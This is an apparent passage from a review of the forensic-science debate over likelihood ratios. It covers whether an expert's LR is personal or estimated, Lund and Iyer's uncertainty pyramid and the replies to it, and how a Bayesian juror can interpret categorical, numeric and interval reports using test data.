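LR = (m + n + 3) / (m + 2)

The starting assumption adds one person to each group, as it did for heads and tails with the coin-tossing machine. The case itself adds one more person known to have the characteristic. The LR is 34 when one person in a sample of 100 has the characteristic, 84 when ten in 1,000 do, and 98 when 100 in 10,000 do. The proportion in the sample is 1% each time, but the evidence is automatically weaker when the sample is smaller.

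In their earlier article, "The LR does not exist", Berger and Slooten wrote that "there is no rational way to use" an interval, and challenged its supporters to show how it should change a person's odds. That challenge is hard to meet if the recipient has to put the expert's LR into her own equation, but Lund and Iyer's juror can meet it because she treats an interval as one more report to interpret.

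Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2016) go further in *Reframing the debate*, arguing that an expert who gives a lower and an upper probability has only partly stated her belief and, strictly speaking, has given the court nothing it can use to evaluate the evidence. They would let her disclose that she had little data. They add that nobody is uncertain about her own probability, because that probability already measures her uncertainty.

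Biedermann, Taroni and their co-authors also argued from decision theory. *The consequences of understanding expert probability reporting as a decision* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2017) treats the choice of what to report as a decision with penalties for inaccuracy. Under one common penalty, an expert who reports a probability q loses (1 − q)² if the proposition is true and q² if it is false. If her actual probability is 0.7, her expected loss is 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 0.9. She minimizes her expected loss by reporting the probability she holds. But the analysis considers only single numbers between 0 and 1, so although it shows which number to report, it doesn't show that a number is better than an interval.

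The subjectivist papers are not entirely consistent with one another either. Taroni and colleagues write that the expert's assignment is uncertain because the true value of the LR is unknown. *Reframing the debate*, by the same four authors, states that no right or true probability exists. The second view fits their conclusion better, because if a true LR existed, it would be natural to ask how far the expert's LR might be from it.

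Taroni and colleagues consider a court that asks how often an expert would obtain an LR like the one reported with items from the same source, and how often with items from different sources. They call the answers useful before an examination but not particularly relevant to evaluating the evidence in a given case. But a juror who follows Morris's method mainly needs to know those two frequencies.

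### Two experts with the same LR

Martire, Edmond and colleagues (2017), in *On the likelihood of "encapsulating all uncertainty"*, agree that it makes little sense to put a confidence interval around a personal belief. They object that courts need to know about other uncertainties, and give the example of a crime in an American city where both the culprit and the suspect spell "colour" with a u.

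Expert A takes the spelling as a sign of British origin. In a database of 9,997 people she finds 98 from the United Kingdom, and the formula gives her an LR of 10,000/100, or 100. Expert B counts only people who have used the word in writing. Three of 497 spelled it the British way, so his LR is 500/5, also 100. Both experts then add 100 new records, half of them from British people who write "colour". A's LR falls to 67 and B's to 11. A court that had heard only "100" from each expert could not have known how differently new data would change their opinions.

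Slooten and Berger reply that such data would be almost impossible. The rate would have jumped from below 1% to 50%, so both experts should suspect that the new records come from a different population. If the 100 records contained a more plausible zero to four "colour" users, A's LR would end up between 97 and 101 and B's between 67 and 120. B's LR would still be less stable than A's, but not dramatically so.

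They are right about the example, but it still shows that identical LRs can rest on different questions, here nationality and spelling, and a court has to judge which question suits the case. Slooten and Berger largely accept this. They want experts to disclose their data, models and assumptions. They also say that if a court has doubts about an expert's competence that the expert does not share, the court should allow for them in its own evaluation, which is very close to saying that the court needs its own LR.

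Martire and colleagues also doubt that an examiner's beliefs count as probabilities when they come from experience rather than calculation. People learn to judge well only in predictable settings where they find out when they were wrong, and examiners seldom learn the truth in casework. Martire and colleagues would therefore test how well examiners perform and how closely different examiners agree on the same evidence.

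### Shrinking the number

Some researchers did not accept that an LR is a belief. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016), a reply to Taroni and colleagues, endorses LRs as the best way to evaluate forensic evidence but disagrees with them about how to treat the uncertainty of an LR. In *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?*, Morrison (2017) defends the view that once an expert has specified the propositions, the population and the properties she will measure, those properties have true distributions. On this view, her LR is an estimate of a true but unknown value, and like other estimates it can be more or less precise.

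Morrison thinks that insisting on subjectivism will put off practitioners and courts. He cites the US Supreme Court's statement in *Daubert*, the leading case on scientific evidence, that knowledge means "more than subjective belief or unsupported speculation". He accepts that experts must use judgment in choosing propositions, data and models. But he wants them to make those choices openly and early, and then report whatever the statistical model produces, so that they have less opportunity to influence the result.

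Morrison proposes moving the LR towards 1, the value at which evidence favours neither side, instead of reporting an interval. A subjectivist who starts with an open mind about the frequency already does this. A frequentist can do it by reporting the end of the interval nearest to 1. If one person in a sample of 100 has the feature, the raw LR is 100, the Bayesian figure is 34, and the end of the interval is 18. Morrison would choose among such procedures by testing which performs best.

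Taroni and colleagues object that reporting the end of an interval is arbitrary, and the figure of 18 does depend on the convention of using 95%. Shrinking an LR towards 1 is also not always cautious. If the findings favour the defendant with an LR of 1/100, shrinking weakens the evidence in his favour. Choosing a procedure by its performance is a reasonably good answer to the objection that the choice is arbitrary, but only in fields with enough test data to compare the procedures.

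*Generalized fiducial factor* (2020) examines how much the starting assumptions matter in practice, using glass fragments from ten years of casework at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. It finds that Bayesian LRs often vary enough to change what a jury would hear, and it proposes a method that does not need prior distributions. The averaging that Slooten and Berger recommend gives each expert a single number, but experts with different starting assumptions can still report different numbers.

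### The defence of the personal LR

The subjectivists thought their critics had confused personal probabilities with guesses. In *The meaning of justified subjectivism*, Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2017) say they mean probabilities that an expert derives from relevant data by open and coherent reasoning. They reject an examiner's unsupported assertion that a chance match is practically impossible. They also cite European guidelines under which an expert may rely on her experience only if she can document it, and must not offer an evaluation if she lacks the knowledge to assign an LR.

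They add that Morrison's procedure also depends on belief, because someone has to decide that the model's output is the right number to report in this case, and whoever reports it is expressing a degree of belief. Morrison grants that a Bayesian calculation with open-minded starting assumptions is no less objective than a frequentist one. So for DNA or glass, the two sides would often have the expert do much the same thing. Their disagreement matters more in practice for fingerprints and cartridge cases, where an examiner who wants to give an LR may have little except experience to base it on.

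The argument about the expert's role continues. Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2025) found "diametrically opposed positions" in an exchange about how courts should use DNA software, and blamed confusion in parts of the field about what expert witnesses are for. In *In defence of subjectivity*, Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026) restate the division of labour as "to each one their own problem", meaning that the expert supplies the LR and the court supplies the prior odds. In their example, a judge might start at a probability of 1/100 for a suspect with no alibi who was found 500 metres from a burglary, and far lower for one who turned up only in a search of a national DNA database.

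Bozza and colleagues call the likelihood ratio "a logical necessity rather than a mere professional convention", on the grounds that the expert and the court must reason coherently while keeping their roles separate. Only coherence is a matter of logic, since a legal system could divide the roles differently.

Their own defence of subjectivity also makes the boundary harder to draw. They point out that a profile frequency of one in a million only describes a database until someone judges that the database suits the case. If the defendant and the person who left the stain belong to an ethnic group that the database does not cover, the figure is irrelevant. In 2008 Aitken and Taroni had assigned the LR to the expert on the grounds that it was objective. By 2026 they said it involves a judgment that may depend on who could have committed the crime, and the court may have heard more evidence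 about that than the expert.

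## 2017 to 2022: the objection that a likelihood ratio is personal, and the replies

By 2017 many leading advocates of LR reporting held that an expert's LR is her own degree of belief. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, agreed, but concluded that Bayes' rule therefore gives a juror no reason to multiply her own odds by an expert's LR.

### Three equations

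The argument is easiest to follow when each number carries its owner's name. For a juror, Bayes' rule is

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × juror's LR

For the expert, it is

expert's posterior odds = expert's prior odds × expert's LR

The usual proposal for courts mixes the two:

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's LR

In 2017, Lund and Iyer presented the juror's equation and a mixed equation, which multiplies the juror's prior odds by the expert's likelihood ratio (LR). They added the expert's equation in 2022. The juror's and expert's equations follow from the laws of probability, but the mixed one does not. A juror whose LR differs from the expert's can still be coherent.

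The mixed equation can still be a good approximation. Lund and Iyer allow a juror to use the expert's LR if it is close enough to her own for her purpose, so the practical problem is how far apart the two could be. The juror may give weight to culprits whom the expert did not consider, or reject the statistical model that turned the data into probabilities. The expert's number may not match the expert's own beliefs very well, since most experts pick a familiar distribution that makes the calculation manageable. Averaging over several models doesn't solve the problem, because another person would weight the models differently.

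Lund and Iyer, who work at a measurement institute, treat the mixed equation as a measurement that the expert makes on the juror's behalf, and measurements need a statement of uncertainty. Here that statement would cover how far the expert's LR might be from the one the juror would reach after carefully reviewing everything the expert had reviewed. This is a reasonable answer to one of Sjerps's questions to supporters of intervals, which was what quantity the interval is for. Even if an expert cannot be uncertain about her own probability, as the subjectivists had replied, she can be uncertain about somebody else's.

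### Fragments of a window

Lund and Iyer used a teaching example that Evett had published in 1977 to show how large the gap could be. Someone breaks a window during a crime, and investigators compare ten fragments from the window with five from a suspect's clothes. They measure the refractive index, which describes how strongly the glass bends light. The window fragments average 1.518458 and the suspect's average 1.518472, a difference of 0.000014.

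An LR for these fragments requires two distributions. One describes how much the index varies within a pane, which determines whether a gap of 0.000014 would be expected from a common source. The other describes how the index varies between windows, which determines how likely glass from elsewhere is to come this close by chance.

In a textbook, Aitken and Taroni model the variation within a pane as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.00004. For the variation between windows, they smooth the readings from 2,269 samples of float glass by three different amounts. In a draft of their article, Lund and Iyer applied these three versions to Evett's fragments and got LRs of 196, 184 and 72.

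The figure is probably low because of a dip in the data. Of the 2,269 samples, 173 have an index of 1.5175 and 72 have an index of 1.5192, but only 18 have 1.5184 and 15 have 1.5185, the recorded values nearest to the fragments. Heavy smoothing fills the dip with samples from either side, which makes this kind of glass look more common and the agreement look like weaker evidence.

Lund and Iyer left these three figures out of the published article and searched more widely. They first needed a rule for deciding which distributions are plausible. For illustration, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which draws a band around the observed data and accepts any distribution that stays inside it. The band for the 2,269 windows extends about 3 percentage points on either side of the data. The band for variation within a pane is based on 49 readings from a single window, so it extends about 19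 points on either side, and many distributions fit inside it.

They then arranged the possible assumptions about variation within a pane in a diagram they call a lattice of assumptions. At the top, the analyst assumes only that the distribution is continuous. Further down, she assumes that it has a single peak, that it is symmetric, or both. Bell-shaped curves with tails of various thicknesses are below these, and the textbook's normal distribution with a known spread is at the bottom. A line between two assumptions means that the lower one is a special case of the upper one.

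For each of several of these assumptions, Lund and Iyer computed LRs from many distributions that satisfied the assumption and stayed inside the bands, and recorded the lowest and highest LR. The range can only widen as the assumptions become looser. Lund and Iyer call the stack of ranges an uncertainty pyramid. An earlier version of the paper (Lund and Iyer, 2016) introduced both ideas with the same glass example.

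The published article shows the ranges in charts, and Lund and Iyer conclude that the choice of distribution can change the LR substantially. A rough calculation can assume that the variation within a pane is normal and that glass like this is as common as it is among the 2,269 samples. The LR is then about 160 for a standard deviation of 0.000015, 240 for 0.000025 and 190 for 0.000045. It rises at first because a gap of 0.000014 between the two averages is slightly large for very uniform glass, and then falls because close averages are weaker evidence of a common source when the glass is very variable. The spread therefore makes little difference within the normal family.

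The distribution between windows can matter much more. Lund and Iyer include one called Jump, which stays inside the band but puts nearly 6% of all windows at exactly the average index of the 15 fragments. With the textbook's spread within a pane, Jump lowers the LR to about 16.

They admit that an analyst might find Jump unrealistic, but they include it because a rule for plausibility is of little use if the analyst can discard anything that passes but looks odd. This is still a weakness of the method, because nobody would have proposed Jump before seeing these fragments, and a Bayesian would give it almost no prior probability. A juror given a range that includes Jump learns what a particular test cannot exclude, which may be far wider than what informed people believe. The drop from 196 to 72 is harder to dismiss, since both figures come from smoothing that the textbook itself used.

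### Scores beyond the data

Lund and Iyer repeated the exercise with simulated fingerprints. A computer program gave similarity scores to 10,000 mated pairs and 100,000 non-mated pairs. The mated pairs scored between 0 and 227, and the non-mated pairs between 0 and 36. A score of 20 was about ten times as frequent among the mated pairs, so a natural estimate of its LR is about 10.

At a score of 37, just above the highest non-mated score, the data put a lower limit on the LR but no upper limit, because non-mated pairs might score 37 once in a million comparisons, or never. An analyst can still calculate a single LR by fitting a smooth curve to the scores, but the result depends mostly on her choice of curve. When Lund and Iyer fitted curves to the untransformed scores with the default settings of a standard statistics program, the result failed their own test of plausibility.

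Lund and Iyer do not deny that the LR has a special place in theory. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that if the probabilities of every finding under both propositions are known exactly, then for any other rule for sorting cases, some cut-off on the LR will catch at least as many true matches with no more false ones. The theorem does not cover LRs calculated from estimated probabilities. Lund and Iyer would treat these as scores, whose usefulness must be shown by testing them on cases with known answers.

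They expected the least disagreement over good DNA samples from one person or a few people, and thought forensic scientists might be well justified in reporting LRs for those samples. They objected to treating the LR as the default in every field.

### Is choosing a model part of an expert's job?

Advocates of LR reporting had argued that experts should not state conclusions, because prior odds and the harm mistakes would cause lie outside their expertise. In 2022 Lund and Iyer applied this argument to the LR itself. A statistician's training helps her think of candidate models and reject those the data contradict. Several models usually remain, and Lund and Iyer argue that her expertise does not help her choose among them. On this view, an expert who puts forward a single LR oversteps her expertise in much the same way as one who says "identification".

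She cannot supply the complete range either, because nobody can try every possible model. Lund and Iyer would have her report the results from as many plausible models as she can, and explain that other models might give values outside the range she reports.

This claim is too broad. Two models can pass the same statistical test without being equally good. Someone who knows how factories make float glass may have sound reasons to reject Jump, even though the 2,269 readings cannot exclude it, and a juror is in a much worse position to make that choice. The claim is more convincing for decisions such as how much to smooth the data, which knowledge of glass may not settle.

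Lund and Iyer also write that an examiner's experience-based opinion is often the best available way to tell whether two impressions share a source. That is consistent with their argument only if an expert may choose a model, or rely on her judgment, as long as nobody treats the result as correct for everyone. So their main objection is to the authority that a single number acquires when an expert presents it.

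### The charge of attacking a straw man

NIST publicised the article in a news release on 12 October 2017, with an example of two experts who both reason correctly but report LRs of 50 and 500. A juror with prior odds of 1 to 100 would reach posterior odds of 1 to 2 with the lower LR and 5 to 1 with the higher. Lund and Iyer later noted that the mixed equation gives no guidance to a juror who hears both experts. Multiplying her prior odds by each LR separately gives two answers, and multiplying them by both would count the same evidence twice.

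NIST later changed the headline and added a note that the institute itself was not making a policy recommendation. The release also quoted Christophe Champod, who thought that arguments about statistical purity missed what matters most to a jury. He thought experts should above all be open about their data and the reasons for their judgments.

Four days after the release, Morrison (2017), in *A response to “NIST experts urge caution”*, warned that it could impede reform. He illustrated the logic of the LR with a blond offender and a blond suspect. The resemblance means little without knowing how common blond hair is, which differs greatly between Stockholm and Beijing. A forensic scientist therefore has to consider both how similar two items are and how typical their shared features are, whether or not she uses the term "likelihood ratio". Morrison argued that an expert who has done this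 should report the result and explain which population she used.

He accused Lund and Iyer of attacking a straw man, an LR based entirely on an expert's untested judgment. He wanted experts to calculate LRs from data and to test the whole system on pairs with known answers under conditions like those of the case. A jury would be justified in relying on the reported LR if the test results were good, and could use a more cautious one if it thought they were mediocre.

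Morrison conceded that some advocates of LRs accept untested judgment, so Lund and Iyer's objection applied to some advocates even by his account. But his proposal answers much of it. Suppose tests show that a system reports an LR of about 100 for mated pairs a hundred times as often as it does for non-mated pairs. A juror who considers the tests relevant then has a reason of her own to use 100. But that reason comes from the test record, and a similar record could give her a reason to rely on a score or a category.

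Morrison also thought that the variation between models should not concern a court. A judge deciding whether to admit evidence asks whether this system works well enough, and it doesn't matter whether another system would have produced a different number. If the two sides' experts disagree, the jury can put more trust in the system that did better in tests. This is sensible for typical cases, but good average performance may hide problems in unusual ones. A fingerprint program could perform very well over 110,000 pairs and still base the LR it assigns to a score of 37 on almost no data.

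Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, agreed that the mixed equation is indefensible and that jurors need their own LR, but wrote that to their knowledge "no one has ever suggested this swap". In their account of a trial, the scientist explains her LR and faces cross-examination, and the jury then accepts, rejects or modifies it. They added that jurors are unlikely to think in terms of odds at all, which makes the dispute more theoretical than practical.

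A juror who accepts the expert's LR is using the mixed equation. This is legitimate if she has considered the expert's reliability and concluded that her own LR would be the same, much as a recipient would adopt the probability of Lindley's calibrated expert. This differs from deferential Bayes in the reasoning before the multiplication, which an observer could not detect from the result.

Gittelson and colleagues also said that the value of evidence is logically an LR, but that the best way to communicate this value is open for discussion. Yet they stated that experts should present the LR in every scientific assessment of evidential weight because it is the most informative summary. That is true for a juror who shares the expert's probabilities. Whether it is true for other jurors depends on how well people can use different reports, which the logical argument about value does not establish.

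Some of their criticisms are stronger. They pointed out that Lund and Iyer worry about the gap between the expert's LR and the juror's, but analyse only how the expert's LR changes with the model. The glass example ignores the chance that someone mixed up the fragments, which could affect a juror's LR far more than the amount of smoothing does. Gittelson and colleagues said that the choice of model often accounts for only a small part of the possible variation. That is a good reason to doubt that an uncertainty pyramid captures the whole problem, but it also makes the expert's number even less suitable as a substitute for the juror's.

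They also replied to the objection that an expert cannot know which culprits a juror has in mind. Ideally, the expert agrees on the propositions and the population with the prosecution and the defence before she testifies. This helps, but the jurors take no part in that discussion and may each weigh the possible culprits differently.

According to Gittelson and colleagues, Lund and Iyer were mostly recommending what courts already do, since lawyers often question experts about their assumptions. Lund and Iyer had partly anticipated this. They compared an explanation of assumptions to a statistical test, which shows whether one analysis is reasonable. They compared a range of results to a confidence interval, which shows what other reasonable analyses would give. Cross-examination also comes too late for a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges, or a defendant deciding whether to plead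 guilty.

They worried most about the consequences of Lund and Iyer's argument. They reported that someone had raised it in an Australian case eleven days after the article appeared. They feared that experts without enough data to calculate an LR would feel free to ignore the laws of probability. They also complained that Lund and Iyer demanded near perfection from LRs while quietly accepting categorical conclusions. In their view, even a purely qualitative opinion should rest on how probable the findings are under each proposition.

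The complaint about emphasis is fair, because the 2017 argument applies to any expert opinion, but nearly all of the article's criticism is of LRs. In 2022 Lund and Iyer said explicitly that a recipient should not take a categorical conclusion at face value either.

### Did anyone recommend the mixed equation?

Lund and Iyer collected quotations to answer the charge that they had attacked a straw man, but some of the quotations support them only weakly. Evett wrote in 1987 and 1998 that the scientist should address the probability of the evidence, but these statements don't cover what the court should do with her answer. Buckleton and colleagues also left this open in a 2020 review, where they wrote that the scientist assigns the LR and leaves the prior and posterior odds to the fact finders. Eight of the eleven people who wrote the 2018 reply also signed that review. A reader could easily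 conclude from the review that the juror supplies only the prior odds, but it is also compatible with a juror who forms her own LR.

Lund and Iyer call this support by omission. They compare it to telling someone that she should have coffee and that making coffee is your job, then bringing her a cup and expecting her to make her own. The comparison fits a reader who is new to Bayes' rule, but the omission is much weaker as evidence of what the writers believed.

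Other quotations explicitly have the recipient adopt the expert's LR. Robertson and Vignaux's model statement for paternity experts applies it directly to the court's odds, as does the sentence that Biedermann and colleagues suggested for handwriting experts in 2018. Also in 2018, Aitken and Nordgaard called a recipient's adoption of the expert's LR "an excellent method" for transferring information.

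The claim that nobody had suggested the swap is therefore wrong, and Robertson was one of the eleven authors who made that claim. The quotations suggest that many writers used a single symbol, LR, for two people's ratios without working out what this implied for the juror. They do not show that most advocates would defend the mixed equation if asked directly.

### Aitken and Nordgaard's derivation

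Aitken and Nordgaard defended the mixed equation in a short letter. They wanted to show that it gives a juror the same answer that one person with the combined knowledge of the juror and the expert would reach. Lund and Iyer reproduce the letter's derivation.

Call the findings E and the two propositions H1 and H2. Let J stand for what only the juror knows, X for what only the expert knows, and S for what they both know. For someone who knows all of it, Bayes' rule says that the posterior odds are

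P(E | H1, J, X, S) / P(E | H2, J, X, S) × P(H1 | J, X, S) / P(H2 | J, X, S)

where the vertical line means "given". Aitken and Nordgaard then removed the juror's private information from the first ratio and the expert's from the second:

P(E | H1, X, S) / P(E | H2, X, S) × P(H1 | J, S) / P(H2 | J, S)

The first ratio is now the expert's LR and the second is the juror's prior odds, so their product is the mixed equation.

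They justified removing J from the first ratio by saying that the findings are independent of what only the juror knows. But two independent things can become dependent once a third is known. Lund and Iyer give the example of two tosses of a fair coin. The tosses are independent, so learning that the second was heads leaves the probability that the first was heads at 1/2. Now suppose we already know that both tosses gave the same result. The probability that the first was heads is still 1/2, but it becomes 1 once we learn that the second was heads. Dropping the second toss from the calculation would wrongly leave it at 1/2.

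The derivation works under stronger conditions:

- The findings must be independent of the juror's extra information, given each proposition in turn and everything the expert knows.
- The propositions must be independent of the expert's extra information, given everything the juror knows.

Suppose the juror has heard an alibi that puts her prior odds that the suspect broke the window at 1 to 10, and the expert knows that one window in 100 has glass like the fragments. Both conditions are met, because the alibi is irrelevant to refractive indices once the source of the fragments is given, and the frequency of the glass alone is no evidence of whether the suspect broke the window. If matching fragments are certain when the suspect broke the window, the expert's LR is 100 and the mixed equation gives combined posterior odds of 10 to 1.

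The findings are not independent of the juror's information if she knows something that affects how probable a coincidence is. In the earlier DNA example, the LR was a million against a stranger but would be 400 against the suspect's brother. If the juror knows that only the brother could have left the stain if the suspect did not, someone with all the information would use 400, while the mixed equation would still use a million.

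Lund and Iyer's own list of conditions contains a mistake. They state the requirement on the findings correctly, but they require the propositions to be independent of the expert's extra information given both the juror's information and the findings. They should condition on the juror's information alone, because the term that Aitken and Nordgaard simplified is the prior odds, which do not take the findings into account.

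The mistake makes the derivation look less useful than it is. Suppose the juror in the window example knows that the fragments match but not how common the glass is, and considers one window in 10 and one in 100 equally plausible. She gives a coincidental match a probability of 0.055, so her LR is about 18 and her posterior odds are 1.8 to 1. When she learns the true frequency, her posterior odds rise to 10 to 1. The expert's knowledge makes a large difference once the findings are known, so the example does not meet Lund and Iyer's printed condition, yet the mixed equation gives the right answer. Their condition would exclude most cases in which an expert can help.

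Lund and Iyer conclude that the conditions amount to assuming that the mixed equation is true. This conclusion is too harsh once the conditions are corrected. The juror's information and the expert's often bear on separate questions, and a court can consider whether they do in a particular case.

Their main objection to the letter, which does not depend on the algebra, is that the derivation uses a single function P for everyone, as though the juror and the expert could disagree only because one of them lacked information. The observers of the coin-tossing machine had all seen the same eight tosses and had no private information. They therefore met Aitken and Nordgaard's conditions automatically, but they still gave different probabilities for the ninth toss. To use the single P, the juror has to accept the expert's choice of model as if it were a fact about the case. She also has to disregard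 the chance that the expert made a mistake, since E in the formula stands for the findings themselves and she has only the expert's report of them.

The letter does show that, under the corrected conditions, a juror who shares the expert's model and trusts her work can use her LR without learning everything she knows. This result is useful for pooling information, but it doesn't show that a juror with a different model, or with doubts about the laboratory, should use the expert's LR.

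### Good's theorem and the second person

Aitken and Nordgaard also joined Taroni and Biedermann in a separate reply in 2018. Lund and Iyer had hoped that forensic scientists would come to see the LR as one possible tool for communicating with decision makers. The four authors answered with Good's theorem, according to which any measure of the value of evidence must depend only on the LR.

The two probabilities in the theorem must belong to the same person. In the burglary example, the value of the ridge detail to the examiner depends on her ratio of 10,000, and the value of the report to the juror depends on the juror's own ratio of 60. The theorem does not require the juror to replace 60 with 10,000. It would apply to the juror in the same way if the examiner had said "identification", so it cannot be a reason to prefer one reporting scale over another.

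An argument for reporting LRs could still begin with Good's theorem, but it would need another premise about communication, such as that the juror shares the expert's probabilities, or that real jurors make better decisions when they hear LRs than when they hear anything else. Lund and Iyer wrote in 2022 that they knew of nobody who had tried to prove, by theory or experiment, that experts communicate best by giving others their own LRs.

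They did accept the four authors' correction on terminology, since their own title had used "weight of evidence" for the LR and not for its logarithm. They rejected a 2020 statement by Biedermann and Kotsoglou that the replies had refuted key claims of the 2017 article. They were right to reject it with respect to the claim that jurors need their own LR, since Gittelson and colleagues had accepted that claim.

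## 2022 to 2024: how a Bayesian juror can use any kind of report

If a juror should not simply adopt an expert's likelihood ratio (LR), she needs another way to arrive at her own. Lund and Iyer described one in 2022 and worked it out in more detail in 2024. In the burglary example, the later paper calls the fingerprint examiner Bert and the person who has to weigh his report Alice. Alice is good at Bayesian reasoning but knows nothing about fingerprints.

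Alice follows Morris's method. Whatever form Bert's report takes, she asks how probable that report would be if the suspect left the print on the doorknob, and how probable it would be if someone else did.

### A category

Suppose Bert reports "identification", and Alice has seen no test results. She assumes only that he has some skill, so she expects "identification" to be more common in mated comparisons, where the prints share a source, and "exclusion" to be more common in non-mated ones. She also expects "inconclusive" to be weaker evidence than either. Within those limits, she treats every combination of rates as equally plausible.

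Averaged over all these combinations, the probability that Bert says "identification" is about 8/15 for a mated pair and 2/15 for a non-mated one. Alice's LR is therefore 4. If her prior odds were 1 to 10, her probability that the suspect left the print would now be about 29%.

Bert's explanation of how he reached his conclusion doesn't help Alice much, because she can't tell what the technical details imply about how often he is right. Laypeople sometimes know enough to judge without a validation study, such as when a shoeprint at the scene has a Nike logo and the suspect's shoe has an Adidas logo. But for ridge detail, Alice needs to see what happened in tests where someone knew the true answer.

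In the example, Bert gives her the results of the 2011 Noblis study of fingerprint examiners. This was a black-box study, meaning it recorded examiners' conclusions on known samples without looking at how they reached them. The table covers the comparisons in which the examiner judged the mark good enough for an identification.

| Conclusion | Mated comparisons (5,969) | Non-mated comparisons (4,083) | Ratio of observed rates | Alice's LR |
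|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 3,663 | 6 | 418 | 358 |
| Inconclusive | 1,856 | 455 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Exclusion | 450 | 3,622 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Lund and Iyer give Alice's LR for "identification" as 358, which they found by simulation. A short calculation gives the same answer. Because she began by treating the possible rates as equally plausible, Bayes' rule amounts to adding one to each of the three category counts, much as it added one to the heads and one to the tails of the coin-tossing machine. The number of identifications becomes 3,664 out of 5,972 for mated pairs and 7 out of 4,086 for non-mated pairs. Her LR is

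(3,664 / 5,972) ÷ (7 / 4,086) = 0.6135 ÷ 0.001713 ≈ 358

Her assumptions about Bert's skill no longer affect the result, because the data fit them so clearly. Nearly all the difference between 358 and the observed ratio of 418 comes from counting seven false identifications instead of six.

Her LR also depends on the size of the study. If the proportions stayed the same, it would be about 157 with a tenth as many comparisons and about 411 with ten times as many. If Bert had made no false identifications in 100 non-mated comparisons, adding one would give a rate of 1/103, so even a perfect record of that length could not raise her LR much above 100. Lund and Iyer therefore object to calling a method simply "validated", because each extra test adds a little information and there is no point at which a method suddenly becomes trustworthy.

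The table also shows that "inconclusive" favours a common source by nearly 3 to 1 in these data, although the word seems to mean that the evidence favours neither side. In a 2014 study of cartridge cases that Lund and Iyer cite, examiners said "inconclusive" in 1% of mated comparisons and 34% of non-mated ones, so in that study it favoured different guns by about 33 to 1.

### A number

Now suppose Bert reports an LR of a billion. Powers of ten are easier to work with, so a billion becomes 9 and an LR of 1 becomes 0. Alice needs two probability curves for the power of ten Bert would report, one if the suspect left the print and one if someone else did.

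Before she sees any tests, her curves are centred on 5 and −5 and have very long tails, because she has little idea what numbers fingerprint examiners produce. With the starting assumptions in Lund and Iyer's appendix, the height of each curve at a distance d from its centre is proportional to 1/(200 + d²). Bert's 9 is 4 away from the first centre and 14 away from the second, so her LR is

(200 + 14²) ÷ (200 + 4²) = 396 ÷ 216 ≈ 1.8

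Lund and Iyer round this to 2. Nothing Bert could report would give her an LR above 2. Her LR would peak if he reported 10 to the power of 15, and larger numbers would give her a smaller LR. Lund and Iyer treat this decline as an artifact of the curves they chose for convenience.

Bert then shows her his test results, which Lund and Iyer invented. In mated comparisons, the powers of ten he reported had a mean of 8 and a variance of 25. In non-mated comparisons the mean was −12.5 and the variance was again 25. As Alice sees more results like these, her two curves approach normal distributions with those means and variances. The height of such a curve is proportional to exp(−d²/50). Bert's 9 is 1 away from the mated mean and 21.5 away from the non-mated mean, so with unlimited data her LR is

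exp((21.5² − 1²) / 50) = exp(9.225) ≈ 10,000

With ten tests of each kind, the same report would have been worth about 64 to her, and with 100 of each about 3,100.

So when Bert reports an LR of a billion, Alice should multiply her odds by about 10,000, however many tests he does. He separates mated from non-mated prints very well, but his scale is much too wide. Each time his LR rises by a factor of ten, hers rises by a factor of only 2.3. If he reports an LR of 1, meaning that the findings favour neither side, hers is about 6. She has in effect worked out a conversion from his scale to her own, which Lund and Iyer call an internal calibration. She would have to do the same with a similarity score from a computer program, and it would be no harder.

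### A range

Lund and Iyer answer Berger and Slooten's challenge about intervals with an example in which Bert reports that his LR is between 100 million and 10 billion.

Deferential Bayes fails here because multiplying Alice's prior odds by the two ends of the range could lead her to opposite decisions. If her prior odds were 1 to a billion, her posterior odds would be 1 to 10 at one end and 10 to 1 at the other. Alice instead treats the range as data, like any other report.

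In powers of ten, the range runs from 8 to 10, with a midpoint of 9 and a width of 2. In Lund and Iyer's example, Alice assumes that the width is independent of the midpoint, given each proposition. Her LR for the range is then her LR for the midpoint multiplied by her LR for the width. Her LR for the midpoint is the same as the one she assigned to the single number. Her LR for the width is 1 at first, since she has no idea whether Bert gives wider ranges for mated pairs or for non-mated ones.

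Test results could change this. Lund and Iyer imagine records in which Bert's ranges average 5 powers of ten wide for mated pairs and 2.5 for non-mated ones. With unlimited data of that kind, and the family of curves they use, a width of 2 has an LR of about 1/3. Alice would then give Bert's range an LR of roughly 3,000, less than she would give "one billion" reported without a range, because Bert's narrow ranges are more typical of prints from different people. Someone who took the narrow range as a sign of precision would adjust the LR in the wrong direction.

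Despite this example, Lund and Iyer see clear advantages in a single number or category over a range when the expert also supplies her performance record, because a range has two parts and Alice needs more test data to interpret it. When an expert has no performance data to offer, they would have the expert give a range, or at least say that other analyses give other answers.

### Two experts

The defence may call its own expert, Carla, who examines the same prints and reports an LR of 30 where Bert reports 100. As with NIST's two experts who reported 50 and 500, deferential Bayes gives Alice no way to choose between the numbers. She needs a single LR for the event that Bert said 100 and Carla said 30, and Bayes' rule gives no basis for getting it by averaging the two.

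Lund and Iyer calculate that without test data this LR would be 4.35, lower than either expert's. Their appendix states Alice's starting assumptions in two conflicting ways, so the exact figure means little. The effect of test data is easier to check. In their invented test records, Bert's reports average 3.5 powers of ten for mated pairs and −2.5 for non-mated ones, and Carla's average 2.5 and −3.5. Each expert's reports have a variance of 5, and Bert's are strongly correlated with Carla's because both experts look at the same prints.

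With unlimited data of this kind, Alice would assign an LR of about 6 to Bert's report of 100 if she heard it alone, and about 11 to Carla's report of 30 if she heard only that. Multiplying these would give about 65, but the correct LR for the pair is about 10, slightly less than for Carla's report alone. Once Alice knows that Carla said 30, a report of 100 from Bert is about as probable for a non-mated pair as for a mated one, so she learns almost nothing from it. Agreeing reports from two experts are therefore much weaker evidence than independent reports would be, and a recipient needs records of both experts working on the same samples to determine how much weaker.

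### Two DNA programs

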